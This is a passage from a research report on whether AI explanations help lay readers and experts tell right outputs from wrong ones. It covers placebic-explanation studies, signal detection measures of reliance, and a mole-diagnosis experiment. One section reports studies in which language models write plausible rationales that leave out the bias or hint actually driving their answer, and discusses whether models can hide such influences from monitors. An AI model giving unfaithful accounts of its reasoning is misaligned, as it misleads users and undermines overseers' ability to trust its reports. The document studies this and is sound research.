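| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason made no difference in the second row, but popular accounts usually report only the first row and conclude that the word "because" is persuasive by itself. Even the first row is weak evidence, because each group had only 15 or 16 people. After an empty reason, 14 of 15 people agreed, compared with 9 of 15 after no reason. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculated that this difference of 33 percentage points has a standard error of 14, and argued that the study is too noisy to support any general claim.

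Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran three more copier experiments with 220 people in all. People agreed less often to "because I don't want to wait" than to "because I feel really sick", so they were paying attention to the reason. Her second and third experiments did not reproduce the original pattern, although the wording was not identical. Ellen Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. That is believable, but it means the original study can't predict how a patient will respond to a diagnosis.

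In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the idea with an AI nutrition app, which 30 people used to plan meals for their mother. One group got real explanations of how the app used the mother's details, another got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and a third got none. Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who got empty explanations and all ten who got real ones.

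The app also recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother liked salad least. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four of the ten people in each of the other groups did. With groups this small, Eiband and colleagues rightly reported only descriptive results. All the participants had a background in IT, so familiarity with software doesn't seem to have protected them.

The trust people report can differ from how they act. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last, then showed them the predictions of an AI that was right half the time. Half the participants also saw bogus explanations. ChatGPT had written these around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics, so they had nothing to do with the predictions. Fewer people followed the AI when they saw these explanations, but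 they reported trusting it more. The trust result is tentative because only 31 people completed the full trust questionnaire. The other result suggests that plausible text does not always persuade. A silly reason can put people off when they have their own ideas about the subject, as they do about winning songs, but a tenant has fewer such ideas about waiver.

In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) also found that people judged a system by how plausible its explanations were. Participants used an image classifier and could observe how often it was right, but they still underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. People judging this way would underrate the horse classifier that relied on copyright tags, even though it got most of its pictures right.

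The clearest comparison between novices and experts comes from outside AI. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) described psychological findings to 81 people without training, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. Each finding came with either a good or a circular explanation, and half the explanations also mentioned brain regions, which had no bearing on the logic.

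All three groups preferred the good explanations, but the irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more satisfying to the untrained people and the students. Among the untrained people, it raised ratings of the circular explanations much more than those of the good ones. It did not impress the experts, who rated good explanations lower when they contained it. In the model, the irrelevant neuroscience left the untrained readers' *a* almost unchanged and raised their *b*, so it made the explanations worse evidence.

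This effect has held up better than the copier study. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues repeated it in 2015 with new groups of students. A related claim, that pictures of brains make an argument more believable, did badly. Michael and colleagues ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people in 2013 and found little or no effect. What seems to persuade is text that looks like part of the reasoning, which is the kind that language models produce. (Whether simple wording persuades more or less than technical wording is a separate matter.)

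Readers may also overestimate how well they have understood. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how each one worked. After trying, people lowered their ratings. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for devices than for facts such as the names of capital cities, perhaps because people know at once when they can't name a capital.

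Later researchers found the same drop when people had to explain how political policies would work. The claim that this exercise also makes people's political views more moderate failed in three close replications by Crawford and Ruscio (2021). None of these studies involved reading an AI's rationale, but they suggest that a reader might stop examining one too early because following an explanation feels much like being able to give it, and few people test whether they can.

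Readers who are reassured by an explanation they cannot check may be applying a sensible habit in the wrong setting. Between people, a detailed and coherent explanation often is evidence. A plumber who can explain exactly why the boiler keeps cutting out is more likely to be right than one who shrugs, because it is hard to invent such an account without knowing about boilers. A lifetime of dealing with people may teach a reader that *a*/*b* is comfortably above 1. That lesson does not carry over to language models, which write a detailed and coherent account of a wrong answer about as easily as of a right one. If this interpretation is correct, warning readers to "think harder" will do little to change the habit.

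### Reasons that the explanation leaves out

A reader who can't check an answer might try to judge how the system reached it, such as whether it based the answer on the evidence or on what she seemed to want. She needs a faithful explanation to do this, though Fok and Weld are right that someone who can check the answer itself does not.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions after some worked examples. In one version, they reordered the options in the examples so that the correct one was always "(A)". The models then picked "(A)" more often, including when it was wrong, and wrote plausible reasons for it. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported answers that fit such biases, and only one mentioned the bias.

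Reasoning traces looked like a possible remedy, because the model writes them before it answers. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this at the AI company Anthropic in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models a question, then asked it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a reader could not have spotted them by looking for short explanations.

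Models can also contradict themselves even when the prompt contains no hint. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a tidy argument each time. The rate varied widely between models, from 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on. All these models are now old.

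Other work from 2025 is more encouraging. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, repeated the hint experiment with hints that took several steps of reasoning to use, and found that the models almost always wrote those steps out. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued similarly that a model struggles to hide an influence it has to reason through, although it can hide one that needs no reasoning.

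This distinction helps developers who want to catch a model planning something complicated. It helps the lay reader less, because the influences most likely to mislead her are simple. Graciela Dela Torre allegedly asked ChatGPT whether her lawyer was gaslighting her, which made it fairly obvious what answer she was hoping for. A model can go along with such a hope without reasoning step by step, and its explanation could consist entirely of points about releases and settlements.

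In each experiment, the explanations gave no sign of the omission. The researchers found it by asking the same thing twice and comparing the answers. A reader can do the same, for example by asking about the dog again as if she were the landlord. If the two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, but she learns much less if they agree, since a model can leave out the same clause both times.

### When trusting without checking is rational

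People routinely accept what pilots, pharmacists and weather forecasters tell them without being able to check it, and they would be foolish not to. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a layperson is often more rational in deferring to an expert than in thinking the matter through herself, because her own reasoning is more likely to go wrong. This is a serious objection to holding an AI's readers to a stricter standard if the AI is usually right.

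The reply is correct but incomplete. In the model, a ratio of 1 leaves belief at 0.70, so a reader whose own guess would be right 40% of the time should take the AI's answer. Fok and Weld make the same point with a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Accepting the AI's answer is sensible, even when it turns out to be wrong. They therefore prefer to judge reliance by whether the AI was *expected* to do better than the person, which they call strategy-graded reliance. This report, however, defines overreliance by outcomes, so a reader can overrely in three cases out of ten while acting reasonably.

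However, the system's record justifies only a belief of 0.70 that the reply is right, and a good explanation doesn't justify raising that to 0.875. Suppose that acting on a right answer brings some gain, acting on a wrong one brings some loss, and ignoring the answer changes nothing. At 0.70, acting is worthwhile if the loss is less than about 2.3 times the gain. At 0.875, it seems worthwhile if the loss is less than seven times the gain. The choice of a film is worth acting on at either level of belief, and a drug dose where an error could kill is worth acting on at neither. Uncritical reassurance does harm when the loss falls between the two limits. For example, a tenant told she can keep her dog might stand to lose four times as much in court as she would gain by keeping it. Refusing to give up the dog would seem worthwhile to her at 0.875, but it isn't at 0.70.

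A reader who trusts an AI without checking it also needs its track record on the kind of question she is asking. The 83% figure for the mole came from skin clinics and meant something quite different in family practice. Similarly, a chatbot's score on a bar exam is weak evidence of how often it is right when a tenant describes her own case, because exam questions include all the relevant facts and her description may not. She also needs to compare the AI with her alternatives. An answer that is right 70% of the time is worth relying on if she would otherwise guess, but not if she has a free appointment at an advice centre tomorrow.

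The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how a novice can choose between experts when she can't follow their arguments. His suggestions included their track records, their interests and biases, what other experts think of them, and how many agree. He warned that agreement counts for little if the other experts would repeat the first one's opinion whether or not it was true, because their agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1, however many of them there are. A doubtful reader might consult a second chatbot, but it may have learned from much the same text as the first and make the same mistakes.

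## How to test whether an explanation helps people judge outputs

To find out whether an explanation helps readers judge outputs, researchers have to look at which outputs the readers accept and which they reject. In many evaluations, researchers instead ask readers whether the explanation helped, which is a poor test because readers who find an explanation convincing will usually believe that it did.

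### What ratings measure

In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), 15 people decided on simulated loan applications with advice from an AI. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones. Each person used both an AI that was right about 90% of the time and a deliberately flawed one that was right about 65% of the time. The software logged every decision, but the paper reports only the ratings, so readers can't tell whether people with interactive explanations caught more of the flawed AI's errors or just felt better about accepting them.

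Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared ratings with performance in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. They showed people photographs of 24 plates of food and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, suggested an answer. It explained each suggestion with either four photographs of plates it classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. A careful reader could catch some errors from these explanations, such as when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. All 65 people in the main group saw both kinds of explanation.

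| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| People's accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| People's accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People trusted the AI more with the ingredient lists but caught fewer of its errors, so a designer who relied on trust ratings would have chosen the worse explanation. The ratings were a better guide to whether to explain at all. People who got either kind of explanation reported more trust than a group of 19 who got none, and they also answered more questions correctly (74% against 68%).

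Buçinca and colleagues also tried a common substitute for the real task. They told another 183 people the true fat content and asked them to predict what the AI would answer. They did equally well with both kinds of explanation (64%), so the test did not reveal the difference in how many errors people caught. They also preferred the similar plates, while people doing the real task preferred the other kind of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI's answer forces people to study its explanation, which they can ignore when their job is to judge food. Asking people to think aloud may have the same effect. When 11 people did the real task while talking through their reasoning, eight preferred the similar plates.

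Ratings give some indication of how readily people accept outputs. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more also followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43), but that is good only if the advice is right.

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, found that people who reported more trust and satisfaction did worse. They gave 136 people an AI's answers to questions about short texts, with various heat maps and written explanations. The group shown the lowest-rated kind of heat map scored highest, although the differences in performance between groups were not significant. As Pafla and colleagues point out, this result needs care because the AI was right only half the time. Anyone inclined to accept its answers was bound to do badly. If the AI had been right 95% of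 the time, the same trusting people might have scored highest.

### Separating discrimination from the acceptance threshold

A fair test starts by measuring the share of right outputs that people accept (*H*) and the share of wrong outputs that they accept (*F*). *F* measures overreliance, and 1 − *H* measures underreliance. An explanation that helps people judge outputs should increase *H* − *F*.

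Psychologists developed signal detection theory to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. It turns the two rates into separate measures of discrimination and the acceptance threshold. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who have to spot inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. In this theory, each output gives the reader some impression of how right it is. Right outputs give a stronger impression on average, but some wrong outputs give a stronger impression than some right ones. The reader accepts an output if the impression exceeds her threshold.

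Discrimination, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong outputs give, measured in standard deviations. The threshold, written *c*, is measured from the midpoint between those averages. If impressions of both kinds follow bell curves of the same width, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve: *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. These are the usual formulas, and *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) also uses them to study when language models decide to act. A *d′* of 0 means that the reader cannot tell right from wrong at all. A negative *c* means that she accepts readily, and a positive *c* means that she is hard to convince.

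If the two readers from the last section accept exactly those answers whose explanations convince them, the one who can check accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so her *d′* is 1.81. The one who cannot check accepts 90% of both, so her *d′* is 0. If a warning about AI errors led the second reader to reject half of all answers, right or wrong, her overreliance would fall from 90% to 50%. Her *d′* would still be 0, because she would have changed only her threshold and would be rejecting right answers as often as wrong ones.

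The formulas fail when someone accepts all or none of the outputs, since *z* is then infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the number shown, so a person who accepts none of 15 wrong outputs gets a rate of 0.5/16, or about 3%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction to measure how well people can tell AI teammates from human ones.

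The food experiment can be redone in these terms. The question had only two possible answers, so getting it right when the AI was wrong meant rejecting the AI's answer. With similar plates, people accepted 78% of right answers and 37% of wrong ones, which gives a *d′* of about 1.1. With ingredients, the figures were 81% and 52%, and *d′* was about 0.8. The ingredient lists came with both worse discrimination and a lower threshold. (These values come from group averages, so they are rough.)

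Total accuracy can hide such differences. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared systems that recommend an answer with systems that help people assess hypotheses. Accuracy was similar, but people given recommendations needed less evidence before accepting something, and domain expertise did not prevent this. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. The paper warns against reading the gain as better judgement, because the effect of explanations on whether people followed advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice.

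### Two explanations with the same accuracy

Suppose a researcher tests two explanations on 100 right outputs and 100 wrong ones. With explanation A, people accept 90 of the right outputs and 60 of the wrong ones. With explanation B, they accept 70 of the right outputs and 40 of the wrong ones. Counting right outputs accepted and wrong outputs rejected, people judge 90 + 40 = 130 outputs correctly with A and 70 + 60 = 130 with B, so accuracy is 65% for both.

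The best choice depends on how often the AI is right in real use and how harmful each kind of error is. The table shows what happens if people in real use accept the same shares of right and wrong outputs as they did in the test. It also includes two policies that need no explanation.

| | A | B | Accept everything | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | 65% | 65% | 50% | 50% |
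| Accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time | 85% | 69% | 90% | 10% |
| Cost per 1,000 outputs if the AI is right 90% of the time and accepting an error costs 10 | 690 | 670 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Cost per 1,000 outputs if the AI is right 50% of the time and accepting an error costs 10 | 3,050 | 2,150 | 5,000 | 500 |

(Rejecting a right output costs 1 in the last two rows.)

If the AI is right 90% of the time and both kinds of error are equally bad, explanation A is clearly better than B, because most outputs are right and people with A reject fewer of those. But accepting every output is better still, with 100 errors in 1,000 outputs compared with 150 for people with explanation A.

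If accepting an error is ten times as harmful as rejecting a correct output, B is better at either level of reliability, though only slightly when the AI is right 90% of the time. In general, A is better if the ratio of these harms is below the odds that the AI is right. At 90% reliability those odds are 9 to 1, just below the ratio of 10 in this example.

The *d′* values are 1.03 for A and 0.78 for B, and the thresholds are −0.77 and −0.14. So B may win only because its readers are stricter, and A with stricter readers might be best. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives a formula for the best threshold based on discrimination, how common the signal is, and the costs and benefits. For an AI that is right 90% of the time and a cost ratio of 10, the best threshold would lower the cost from 690 to about 575 with A, but only from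 670 to 660 with B. This suggests using A and telling readers plainly how much worse it is to accept an error.

That advice depends on the assumption of bell curves. If A's readers instead became stricter by rejecting a random third of what they now accept, they would accept 60 right outputs and 40 wrong ones, which is worse than B. To check which account is closer to how people behave, a researcher can ask them how sure they are of each judgement, or change the payoffs, and see how *H* and *F* move together. The difference of 0.25 in *d′* could also easily be noise, because with 200 judgements for each explanation its standard error is about 0.28.

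### Ratios that need a first answer

Many researchers measure reliance by how people change their minds. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people to answer first, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise. They calculate two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switched to the AI's right answer, out of all cases in which their first answer was wrong and the AI was right.
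- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which people kept their own right answer, out of all cases in which their first answer was right and the AI was wrong.

Both ratios are 1 for a perfect judge. Collecting a first answer makes sense because, when someone ends up with the AI's wrong answer, the final answer alone doesn't show whether the AI misled her or she would have made the same mistake without it.

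But the ratios, like the narrow definitions in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, leave out every case in which the person's first answer and the AI's advice agree, which can be most of the data. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten sets of decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos, and found that people disagreed with the AI in only about a third of cases.

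The ratios don't work well for people with very high or very low expertise. A property lawyer who is always right and never changes his answer tells right advice from wrong perfectly. His relative self-reliance is 1, but his relative AI reliance is undefined (zero divided by zero) because he never starts out wrong. For the tenant, who has no first answer, both ratios are undefined. An experimenter could ask her to guess first, but the ratios would then measure how attached she is to her guess, not whether she can tell if ChatGPT's answer is right. *H* and *F* can be measured for both people because they require only a decision to accept or reject.

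The experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues introduced the ratios comes close to this problem. They asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and people's first answers were right only about 55% of the time. The AI was right 86% of the time in general, but the researchers chose reviews so that it misjudged about half of them. One group also saw highlights of the words that had influenced the AI. Relative AI reliance was 30% without highlights and 39% with them (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was 72% without them and 69% with them, which was not a significant difference.

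With the highlights, people followed right advice 9.3 percentage points more often and wrong advice 2.4 points more often. The difference is 6.9 points, with a standard error of roughly 6 if the four rates are independent. The highlights may have helped people tell right advice from wrong, but they may also have only made people more willing to follow any advice. Schemmer and colleagues reject the second possibility because self-reliance would then have fallen significantly as well, but the data are too imprecise to rule it out.

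*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows the pattern more clearly. Explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with highlighted features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. A lower threshold would produce opposite changes like these.

Berger and colleagues calculated *d′* and *c* from cases of disagreement. On average, people adopted the AI's answer in 34% of cases when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. These averages give a *d′* of about 0.4 and a *c* of about +0.6, so people discriminated poorly and were stubborn. Four of the ten sets included explanations, in 16 versions with more than 50,000 decisions. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall change in either measure. The comparison is somewhat imperfect because three of the 16 versions showed an explanation without the AI's prediction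 and one only stated the AI's accuracy. Still, if explanations reliably improved discrimination, a collection this large should have shown some sign of it.

Researchers have not settled on one measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, which reviews the competing approaches, found little research on whether they are valid across different domains. Which measure to use should depend on the reader. The ratios measure whether advice improves the decisions of people who can already attempt the task, and *H* and *F* also work for people who cannot.

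### Whether confidence matches accuracy

Whether people accept or reject an output doesn't show how confident they are. A tenant who is 60% sure of an answer may ask for a second opinion, while one who is 95% sure may not. People are well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the outputs they consider 80% likely to be right are right. A researcher can measure calibration by grouping outputs by stated confidence, finding the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size.

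Calibration alone is not enough, because a reader can achieve it without judging anything. If the AI is right 70% of the time and she says "70%" for every output, her calibration is perfect and her discrimination is zero. The Brier score takes both into account. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is her stated probability that the output is right and *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. For the readers in the last section, the scores are as follows:

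| Reader | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Can check, and updates correctly | 0.13 |
| Cannot check, and always says 70% | 0.21 |
| Cannot check, but updates as if she could | 0.26 |

The last reader would do better to ignore the explanations. A test of calibration needs to ask people how likely the output is to be correct, as a percentage. Schemmer and colleagues instead asked people to rate their confidence in their own decisions on a seven-point scale, which can show whether confidence rose or fell but not whether it was justified.

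### What a reader's judgement is worth

Decision theory offers another way to combine these measures with the severity of errors. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as how much a signal could reduce expected loss if someone used it optimally, so a signal that would never change the best action has no value.

Out of 1,000 outputs from an AI that is right 90% of the time, explanation A's readers reject 90 right ones and 40 wrong ones. If rejecting a right output is as bad as accepting a wrong one, it would be better to accept these 130 outputs too, since most of them are right. The readers' judgement then has no value, even though their *d′* is well above zero. If accepting a wrong output is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, rejecting the 130 is the better choice. Counting each rejected right output as one unit of harm, the best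 policy without any judgement would be to reject everything, which does 900 units of harm. Using the readers' judgement reduces the harm to 690 units, so the judgement is worth 210. For explanation B, it is worth 230.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use the same approach to find out why people with AI advice do worse than an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and chooses between the person's own answer and the AI's. Part of the shortfall, which they call reliance loss, comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The rest, discrimination loss, comes from following it on the wrong cases.

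Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 questions, and the AI is right on 60 and the person on the other 40. She would get 60 right by always following the AI and 100 by choosing perfectly between the two answers, so good judgement could gain her at most 40 more. She follows the AI on 70 questions, and it is right on 50 of them. She is right on 20 of the 30 questions where she keeps her own answer, so she gets 70 right in total. If she had still followed the AI on 70 questions but chosen them perfectly, she would have got 90. She therefore gains 10 of the possible 40, loses 10 by following the AI too often and loses 20 by following it on the wrong questions.

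Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Helping people spot the AI's errors could therefore have improved their performance a lot, while a general warning to trust it less would have made little difference.

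Under the framework, an explanation that a system calculates from the case and its own output tells an ideal reader nothing new, because she has already drawn every conclusion from those two things. Explanations can therefore help only because real readers have limited time, attention and knowledge. That is reasonable, but it makes the ideal reader a demanding standard for the tenant, who could have read her contract more carefully but would not have learned about the Supreme Court ruling from it. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) acknowledges a similar limit. Its method measures what an ideal decision-maker could gain from information, so a large unused value shows that there is room for improvement, but not that a particular reader could achieve it.

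### Predicting what the model will do

Some researchers test an explanation by whether it helps people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal designed a test that avoided several flaws in earlier ones. They measured how well people predicted the model before and after seeing explanations, using different cases from the ones explained. They also balanced the cases between those the model got right and those it got wrong, because people could otherwise score well by giving the true answer and assuming the model would agree.

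Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on film reviews and income data. They found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME helped with the income data, and a method based on similar cases helped people predict how the model would respond to changed inputs. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped, which agrees with what Buçinca and colleagues found that year.

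Yanda Chen and colleagues (2023) adapted the test to rationales in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* Suppose a model says that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, both of its answers are correct, but the rationale has misled her about the model. Chen and colleagues found that rationales from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often led to wrong predictions like this, and that more plausible rationales did not make the predictions more accurate. Those models are now old, and the 2026 work described earlier found that newer models' self-explanations did improve predictions.

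This test is useful for developers and regulators, who need to know how a system will behave on cases nobody has tried yet. It is much less useful for the tenant, who needs to know whether one answer is right. The penguin case shows that a reader can fail to predict a model that is right every time.

### Language models as stand-ins for readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and a designer may have hundreds of explanations to compare. A cheaper alternative is to simulate the reader with an algorithm. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Valerie Chen and colleagues (2022) trained simple algorithms on the information that an explanation would give a person. If an algorithm could not learn the task from that information, people probably couldn't either. The researchers compared the results with those of real people and found that the method identified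 which explanations would help. The method works as a filter, because a failure suggests that the explanation lacks the necessary information, but a success shows only that the information is there for someone who can use it.

Recent comparisons with people give reasons for caution about asking a language model to respond as a patient or a tenant would. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave language models detailed information about real people and compared the models' answers with those people's own in 19 studies. The correlation was only about 0.2 on average. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) slightly reworded moral scenarios in ways that changed their meaning. People's judgements shifted a good deal, but the models' judgements often changed little.

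Neither study was about explanations. To test those, a stand-in must also lack the knowledge that the real reader lacks. A language model that knows about terms requiring changes to be in writing can notice when a rationale leaves them out, and telling it to act like a layperson does not remove that knowledge. It may also share blind spots with the model that wrote the rationale and accept errors that a property lawyer would catch. Stand-ins could therefore err in either direction. They are reasonable for filtering out explanations that are garbled or contradict themselves, but they can't yet show that an explanation is safe for people who are unable to check it.

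### A test protocol

The following steps would suit the mole classifier or a legal chatbot.

1. **Recruit each intended audience.** Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 274 papers on healthcare and excluded 18 because the participants had no relevant knowledge, as when people without medical training judge predictions of breast cancer. Doctors would be equally unsuitable for testing a patient's sheet. Some participants from each audience should also do the task without AI, to show how much they know.

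2. **Fix a known share of wrong outputs.** The errors should be ones the system really makes, since invented errors may be easier to spot. Half wrong gives the most precise estimate of *F* relative to *H*, but people who keep meeting errors become suspicious, so their threshold will be stricter than in real use. A quarter wrong, as in the food experiment, is a fair compromise. The researcher should then recalculate accuracy and cost for the system's real error rate, as in the example of A and B.

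3. **Include prediction-only and empty-explanation controls.** One group should see the output alone, and another should see the output with an explanation that looks right but carries no information. Lai and Tan (2019) did this with a random heat map in an experiment on fake hotel reviews. By their ranking, which Guo and colleagues report, people did better with the random map than with the prediction alone. The likely reason is that the AI was right 87% of the time and people only 51%, so anything that made people accept more would raise their accuracy. Without this control, a researcher could credit a real heat map with a benefit that a meaningless one also provides. People did best when the system simply stated its accuracy, so that deserves a group as well.

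4. **Pay for accuracy.** Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct decision on top of a fixed fee. The maze experiments showed that higher pay reduces overreliance, so a study with only a flat fee may exaggerate it. If accepting an error is ten times as bad in real use, the payments should reflect that too.

5. **Keep the task natural.** People should not think aloud. Asking for a first answer is also an intervention, since Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people decided better when they had to commit themselves before seeing the AI's answer. If the researcher wants the two reliance ratios, a random half of the participants can give first answers, which also shows how much this changes their behaviour.

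6. **Test the interaction of explanation with expertise.** The researcher should calculate how much the explanation changes *d′* in each audience, compared with the empty one, and then test the difference between those changes. It is a common mistake to find a significant benefit for doctors and none for patients, and to conclude that the explanation works better for doctors. The two effects may be almost the same size, with one just above the line for significance and the other just below it.

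The last step needs many more judgements than the others. With 200 judgements per explanation in each audience and acceptance rates like those of A and B, the difference in how much the explanation helps the two audiences would have a standard error of about 0.4 in *d′*. The explanation would have to raise doctors' *d′* by about 0.8 more than patients' before the researcher could be reasonably sure of any difference, and B's readers have a *d′* of only about 0.8. Four times as many judgements would halve the standard error. These estimates are optimistic because judgements by the same person tend to be similar, so recruiting more people helps more than showing each person more cases.

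## Experiments comparing experts and non-experts

To show that an explanation works differently for experts and lay people, an experiment needs many judgements from both groups on the same task. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 26,000 judgements on skin diagnosis but gave the two main groups different tasks. Their paper, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, concludes that rationales mislead lay people when the AI is wrong, while experienced doctors resist its errors. *Nature Medicine* published the final version on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. The conclusion about lay people is well supported, but the one about doctors is much less secure.

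### Lay people judging moles

Xu and colleagues asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether moles in photographs were melanomas or harmless. Participants first learned the usual warning signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry and an irregular border, and then each judged 12 photographs with help from an AI that was right about ten of them. Some saw only the AI's prediction with a confidence score (a "bare prediction"). Others also saw a heat map, three similar past cases or a rationale.

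People were right about 69.7% of the photographs without the AI and 75.8% with it. The table shows how much each version changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar past cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

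Rationales helped accuracy most when the AI was right and hurt it most when the AI was wrong, but neither difference from predictions alone is statistically significant by itself (p = 0.18 and p = 0.11). The combined effect is significant (p = 0.03), so the evidence is stronger that rationales made people's accuracy depend more on whether the AI was right.

That could happen only because rationales lower the acceptance threshold. Suppose people were initially right about 70% of the photographs, both among those the AI got right and among those it got wrong. A gain of 13.4 points then means people with rationales switched, on balance, to the AI's right answer in 45% of the cases where they had been wrong. A loss of 21.1 points means they switched to its wrong answer in 30% of the cases where they had been right. For bare predictions, the figures are 29% and 21%. These rates give a *d′* of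 about 0.4 with rationales and 0.25 without, a difference that could easily be noise, while the threshold *c* is about 0.3 with rationales and 0.7 without. The pattern is similar if people were initially right about only 50% of the photographs that the AI got wrong. So the rationales made people more willing to accept the AI's answers, but did not clearly make them better at telling which answers were right.

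The way the researchers produced the rationales helps explain this. An image classifier made the predictions. The researchers then gave each photograph and its label to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, and asked it to explain the diagnosis to a lay person. GPT-4V had played no part in the diagnosis, so its explanation could match the classifier's actual basis for the diagnosis only by chance. GPT-4V also justified wrong labels as readily as right ones, like the imagined language model that said the horse classifier had noticed a mane and hooves.

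In one case, the classifier had labelled a harmless but unusual mole as melanoma. GPT-4V's rationale included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half." A participant who had just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign could see in the photograph that the mole was somewhat lopsided and feel that she had checked the answer. But judging how much asymmetry matters takes experience that a short tutorial cannot give. Xu and colleagues report that the signs cited in the rationales were rarely invented. More often, they were only partly present or hard to make out.

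The instructions to GPT-4V may have made the rationales more persuasive than usual. GPT-4V had to list only the signs it was certain of and add nothing else, so it could not express doubt or suggest seeing a doctor. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given the rationales a confident tone. Rationales that also mentioned signs against their conclusions might have misled fewer people.

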